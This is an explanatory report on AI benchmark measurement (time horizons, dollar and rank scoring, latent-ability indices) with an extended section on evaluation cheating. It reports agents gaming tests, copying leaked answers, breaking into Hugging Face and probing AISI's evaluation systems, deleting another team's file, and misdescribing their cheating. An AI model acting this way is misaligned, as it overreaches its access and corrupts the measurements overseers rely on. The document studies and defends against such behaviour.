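The human times also depend on who was timed. METR's contractors are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. An engineer who already knew the code would be faster, so METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

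Counting only successful attempts, by contrast, lowers the estimated horizons. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish, but that attempt is left out of the average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

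These errors affect the rate of progress less. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon doubles too, but the time between doublings stays the same. That doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. It could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which is untested.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. For models released since 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days on METR's old suite and every 131 days on the January suite. METR attributes the difference mainly to the new suite's slightly different mix of task difficulty.

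Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that its results are becoming more sensitive to choices like this as models solve more of the suite's tasks. It had just corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

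Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both look like the same tenfold jump on METR's chart.

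Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. It changes the estimates most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nobody knows the curve's shape beyond about 30 hours, which is the bigger concern for current models because another flat stretch there would make progress look faster than it is.

### Payment

SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs, scores an agent by the money it would have earned. Each job has a price, and the agent gets all of it if the grader passes the work and nothing if not. If job $i$ has price $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

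$$\text{earnings} = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Dividing the agent's earnings by the total price of all the jobs gives the weighted fraction used for partial credit, with prices as the weights instead of values chosen by a designer. Prices are appealing as weights because clients set them before anyone thought of using the jobs as a test.

Scoring agents by their earnings assumes that a job's price reflects its value or difficulty. But clients also pay more for urgent work, and they may misjudge a job and offer too much or too little. The earnings also differ from what an agent would make in a real market, because the price of a job will fall once agents can do it cheaply.

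Money can also make a benchmark effectively very small. Take nine jobs at $250 and one at $7,750. An agent that completes the nine small jobs passes 90% of the benchmark and earns 22.5% of the money, while an agent that completes only the large one passes 10% and earns 77.5%. The number of equally priced jobs that would give a comparable margin of error is roughly

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 1.6$$

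so the earnings are about as precise as a pass rate from fewer than two jobs.

Scores in dollars are not always based on what people are paid for real work. In YC-Bench, the agent runs a simulated company that starts with $200,000. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's runs, Fable 5.1 ended with $1.11 million on average and GPT-6 Astra with $670,000. These amounts depend on the simulation's rules rather than on offers from real clients.

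### Medals and contest places

GDPval ranks an agent's work against one professional's, while MLE-bench compares an agent with a whole field of contestants. It uses past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle and reports how often the agent's result would have won a medal. The grader scores the agent's predictions, finds where that score would have placed on the contest's leaderboard, and checks that place against Kaggle's medal cut-offs.

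Those cut-offs depend on the size of the field. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams entered, but in the top 10% if 1,000 or more did. Medals from different competitions can therefore represent quite different achievements, even if the entrants were equally good. An improvement that does not cross a cut-off also leaves the medal rate unchanged.

ALE-Bench uses programming contests in which contestants seek the best solution they can find to a problem, such as a good schedule or layout. Its raw scores can't be averaged sensibly because each problem has its own units, and on at least one problem a lower score is better. The benchmark therefore also reports the agent's rank among the human entrants and converts that rank to a performance figure on a contest rating scale. In the AgentTime runs, GPT-6 Astra's average performance was 3,067, compared with 2,518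 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,398 for Fable 5.1.

Ranks exaggerate small differences when many entrants have similar scores. If 200 of 1,000 entrants scored between 9,000 and 9,050 points, an agent that improves by about half a percent can gain 200 places, while the same improvement near the top might gain none. Working time also matters. The AgentTime averages combine runs in which agents were told to work for anywhere from 10 minutes to 4.2 hours, whereas the people in a contest all had the same deadline.

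### One scale for many benchmarks

Latent-ability models take a different approach and estimate difficulty from the results themselves, without timing or paying anyone. They come from item response theory, a set of methods for designing and scoring school and university tests. In its simplest form, the chance $p$ that an agent passes a task depends only on the agent's ability $a$ and the task's difficulty $d$:

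$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

The calculation finds the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the recorded passes and failures. It can connect two benchmarks as long as some agents have attempted both. For example, suppose each benchmark counts as a single item, and agent A scores 60% on benchmark X and 20% on benchmark Y. The left-hand side is 0.41 for X and −1.39 for Y, so Y is 1.79 units harder. Agent B has attempted only Y and scored 50%, so its left-hand side is 0 for Y. For X it should be 1.79, which corresponds to a score of 86%.

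That prediction assumes one number captures an agent's ability. If B is unusually good at the kind of work in Y, it will score lower on X than predicted.

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index in this general way. Lee's September comparison of three leading models, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, much as it does with a plain average, although the index does account for differences in difficulty.

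The scale's units are also arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so a model scoring 166 is not "1% better" than one scoring 164, and the scores don't show what either model can do. Epoch AI accepts that limitation because it lets the index include benchmarks without measured human times.

METR's time horizon amounts to an item-response model in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities from their own model, without converting them into hours, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's estimates, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to which models are more capable, and by how much, than to how many hours of human work each can do.

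## Score gaming and leaked answers

Scores reported in hours, dollars or ranks are all calculated from a record of which tasks an agent passed and failed. An agent can pass a task without having the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. This happens in four ways, which need different remedies. A fifth problem lowers the score instead. In the invented examples below, the agent must write a program that sorts a company's invoices by due date, and hidden tests check the program.

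| Cause | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental loophole | The test invoices are already in order, so a program that sorts nothing passes | Too high |
| Deliberate score gaming | The agent can't get the sorting to work, so it targets the tests instead of the task | Too high |
| Answer seen in training | The model's training data included the solution, and the agent reproduces it | Too high |
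| Answer found during the trial | The agent finds the solution online and copies it | Too high |
| Unforeseen solution | The agent correctly uses the accounting software's own sorting function, but the tests expect a new one | Too low |

The first two are often hard to tell apart, because it is rarely clear from a transcript whether an agent understood that it was taking a shortcut. This doesn't affect the validity of the score, and NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whatever the model understood. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, since telling an agent not to cheat can't stop it from benefiting from a loophole it hasn't noticed.

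People can leak answers too. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent harness in τ-bench's official repository included real benchmark tasks in its worked examples. They dropped that harness from their results.

Evaluators looking for cheating can easily overlook unforeseen solutions, such as the τ²-bench booking in which Opus 4.5 did better than the designers had planned. They can also mistake valid solutions for cheating, particularly in cybersecurity, where a legitimate attack on the target can look like an attempt to steal the answer.

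### How common it is

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley showed that an agent could get high scores on eight well-known benchmarks without doing the tasks (Buntz, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, 2026). The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

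Cheating can greatly inflate ordinary scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking problems from Cybench. With neutral instructions, the models passed 41.5% of trials on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, including one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs.

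Part of that difference may come from the set-up, since Kouremetis gave the agents web search, and solutions to these problems have been published. The neutral instructions didn't forbid looking them up, and a professional might well do so. But a copied solution isn't evidence that an agent can find a weakness by itself, which most readers would infer from the score.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it in some cybersecurity trials. More capable models did not attempt it more often. NIST cites another study in which more capable models did cheat more often, on benchmarks that the researchers had deliberately made impossible. Some leading models cheated on those benchmarks in a majority of cases.

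Impossible tasks may be especially likely to provoke cheating. AISI once misconfigured a task so that no agent could solve it, and one model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A broken task can therefore both fail capable agents and encourage agents to game the score.

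The AI security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison between models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a large file that another team was using. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

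| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates measure how often a model cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios, not how much cheating has inflated its score on any other benchmark. Small differences near the top deserve little weight, because a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%.

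A model may also work out which test it is taking, and if the test is public, it can then search for the answers. Anthropic found that one model had recognised BrowseComp, a public benchmark of web research (cited in Wilson, 2026, *What I learned from cheating clankers*).

### Separating the agent from the answers and the grader

The easiest precaution is an instruction not to cheat, which is worth including but not enough on its own. In Kouremetis's tests, the share of trials with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and an anti-cheating instruction made four models cheat more often.

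Removing the opportunity to cheat works better, so designers should store reference solutions, hidden tests and scoring rules outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't find them there during the trial. This barely reduces realism, because a real worker doesn't have an answer key either.

Answers on the open web are hard to keep from an agent that can browse it. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located the correct answer to an AssistantBench task online. When the evaluation company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' scores fell by about 15%, according to NIST. Some of that fall could be because the models also lost access to legitimate material on the site.

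Blocking one site doesn't stop an agent from finding copies of the answers on others, so a stricter benchmark allows only the sites that a task needs, or none. A bug-fixing task loses little realism if the agent has an offline copy of the documentation instead of web access. But web research tasks consist mostly of using the web, so evaluators have to leave it available and rely on reading the transcripts to check whether agents found leaked answers.

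The grader also needs a fresh environment. After the trial, the evaluation harness copies only the finished work to a clean machine with the original tests and grades it there, much as PaperBench reruns submissions on a new machine. Other changes the agent made, deliberately or not, then can't affect the grade. The software that records the score should also be separate from the program under test, because a clean machine doesn't stop that program from reporting false results about itself.

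This makes the task somewhat less realistic, because the instruction has to specify exactly what the agent should hand in. It can also cause correct work to fail, for example when a working program needs a library that the agent installed only on the first machine. Some outcomes, such as a running server or a configured desktop, are hard to move, so the grader can instead inspect the agent's environment from outside, using permissions that the agent doesn't have.

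In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment reduced cheating without lowering the agents' success on the tasks. The cheating rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

Separating the agent from the grader is much harder once a benchmark has been built. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a follow-up to the Berkeley audit, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one coding agent look for flaws in ten benchmarks and another repair them. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when the first agent searched again, the share of tasks it could pass by cheating had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already kept the agent and the grader well apart before the repairs.

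Further rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on all four benchmarks, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. This attacker found nothing more on those two, but a stronger one might. The other six benchmarks had faults in their basic design, which small code repairs can't fix.

Publishing the grader's code helps outsiders find mistakes in it, but future models may train on that code. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code and keep the answers to the scored tasks private.

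### Private and renewed tasks

None of these measures help if the model saw the answers in training. This apparently happened with some SWE-bench Verified tasks before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Private tasks prevent the problem as long as they stay private, so Gray Swan does not publish its test items.

Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret makes it much harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders found many of the known faults in τ-bench, WebArena and KernelBench by reading the tasks and running the graders. With a private benchmark such as FrontierCode, readers mostly have to trust the developers. Designers can reduce this problem by publishing a representative sample and letting independent auditors see the rest. When a model is tested on its company's servers, the company also receives the tasks, so their secrecy depends partly on the company's rules for storing data.

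Comparing scores on public and private tasks can reveal contamination, but it takes many tasks. Suppose an agent passes 70% of 200 public tasks and 60% of 200 private ones. The margin of error on the 10-point gap is about ±9 points, so the gap is barely statistically significant. Harder private tasks could also explain it. Evaluators can check this by running a model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared. If that model shows the same gap, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

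Maintainers can protect a benchmark whose older tasks have leaked by replacing them with new ones, which should come from material more recent than the models' training data. FrontierCode's maintainers spent 40 hours per task. At that rate, replacing 50 tasks takes 2,000 hours. The new scores also aren't comparable with older ones unless evaluators rerun some earlier agents on the new tasks.

### Matching held-out tasks to the claim

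Held-out tasks are ones that an agent's developers do not see while they build it. The broader the claim the developers want to make, the more these tasks should differ from the development tasks. New requests to the same airline are enough to show that an agent can handle that airline's bookings. Showing that it can do customer service in general requires holding out whole businesses, with their own policies and tools, and showing that it can do office work in general requires holding out whole kinds of work.

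Suppose an agent scores 82% on its development tasks, 80% on new requests to the same airline and 55% on requests to an unfamiliar hotel chain. The 80% supports the claim that the agent handles the airline's requests well. The 55% is much better evidence about its customer service ability in general, and the drop shows that some of the agent's success came from knowing the airline's rules. Without the hotel tasks, evaluators could mistake the benefit of a prompt full of advice about baggage allowances for general ability.

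Broad held-out tests are expensive to build and give less precise scores. If 200 tasks come from four unfamiliar businesses, and results within each business have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error at a 50% pass rate is ±23 points, compared with ±7 if all the results were independent. Using more businesses with fewer tasks each would give a better estimate, but each business needs its own database, tools and policy. Developers also can't study failures on hidden tasks, so they need a separate open set.

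### Running trivial agents before release

Before publishing a benchmark, designers should run it on agents that clearly lack the capability it tests. Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes an agent that gives an empty response to every task, and any task it passes needs attention. Designers can also try agents that refuse everything, return the input unchanged or give the same answer each time. These tests mainly catch accidental loopholes, such as the invoices that were already in order.

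They take little effort and need not make the benchmark less open or realistic. However, designers may delete every task that a trivial agent passes, including those in which the right action is to change nothing. It is better to keep those tasks and publish the trivial agent's score alongside the others.

Trivial agents reveal only the loopholes that take no skill to exploit. Finding the rest requires deliberate attempts to cheat, such as FrontierCode's attacks on its own rubrics.

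### Reading transcripts for cheating

Evaluators also review transcripts to catch cheating that the design did not prevent. In Kouremetis's study, a language model compared every tool call in 1,518 transcripts with a written definition of cheating. Under this definition, agents could look up general techniques but not solutions to the problem itself. A program then searched for signs the model had missed, such as visits to pages with published solutions. Where the two disagreed, the model checked again, and a person settled the remaining cases.

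*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models perform the first of these steps. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 transcripts in which agents cheat while doing machine-learning research. In 41, the agent cheated of its own accord. For the other 128, a model inserted cheating commands into a real transcript and adjusted the later results to fit. The median transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating.

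The reviewing model has to name the exact commands. Precision $P$ and recall $R$ here refer to commands instead of whole trials. For each transcript, the two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and Li and colleagues average each measure over all the transcripts.

| Reviewing model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
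| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.6 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 33.0 | 37.4 |

GLM-5.2 came last even though it had written the inserted cheating. Opus 5 scored best, with an F1 of 64.88. F1 counts false alarms as well as missed cheating, so this score doesn't mean that Opus 5 detects 65% of cheating. A reviewer that names a transcript's only cheating command along with one innocent command gets an F1 of 67, although a person following up would find the cheating at once. Even so, Opus 5 missed a good deal of the cheating, with an average recall of about 73%.

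Obvious cheating is easier to catch. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model grader was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests only slightly improved detection.

HackBench has no clean transcripts, so it can't measure how often a reviewer wrongly flags an honest trial. This error rate matters most when cheating is rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of cheating trials and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 trials involve cheating, it would flag 9 of them and about 20 honest trials, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. If 330 involve cheating, about 96% of its flags would be correct. A person therefore needs to check the flags, especially for the models that cheat least.

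Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their attempted cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by contrast, 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale, which often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Written reasoning can help a reviewer find cheating, but an agent may have cheated even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

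According to *BenchShield* (2026), even when a run is correctly flagged for cheating, ordinary records almost never show whether the attempt affected the score. An agent may try a shortcut, fail, and then solve the task properly. Determining this requires extra logging in the grader.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. The method misses other forms of cheating, so the cheating rates it reports are minimums. It is better for comparing models' tendency to cheat than for correcting the scores of an existing benchmark.

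### Scoring a flagged trial

Once reviewers confirm a flag, evaluators can score the trial as zero, exclude it, or publish results with and without the cheating. In an invented test with ten trials per agent, agent A has four honest passes, three flagged passes, one flagged failure and two honest failures. Agent B has five honest passes and five honest failures.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
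| Ignore the flags | 7 of 10 = 70% | 50% |
| Score flagged trials as zero | 4 of 10 = 40% | 50% |
| Exclude all flagged trials | 4 of 6 = 67% | 50% |
| Exclude only flagged passes | 4 of 7 = 57% | 50% |
| Publish two figures | 70% and 40% | 50% and 50% |

Agent B leads only when flagged trials score zero. FrontierCode 1.1 gives a zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution. This removes the reward for cheating, but an honest pass flagged by mistake also loses its credit. If one of A's three flagged passes was honest, A should have scored 50%. A zero also doesn't prove that the agent lacked the ability, because it might have solved the task without a shortcut available.

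Exclusion avoids that assumption and makes sense when the fault lies with the evaluator, as it did with the harness that contained benchmark tasks. It works badly when the agents themselves cheat. If they cheat mostly on tasks that are hard for them, excluding those trials makes the test easier, especially for the agents that cheat most.

Reporting two figures, such as Kouremetis's 41.5% and 26.1%, shows readers how much the score depends on the flags. The lower figure is safer for a ranking, provided people have checked the flags. Neither figure shows how agent A would have done on its four flagged trials without the loophole. It might have passed anywhere from none to all four, for a total between 40% and 80%. The evaluator can narrow that range by closing the loophole and rerunning those trials. If A passes one of them, it scores 50%, the same as B.
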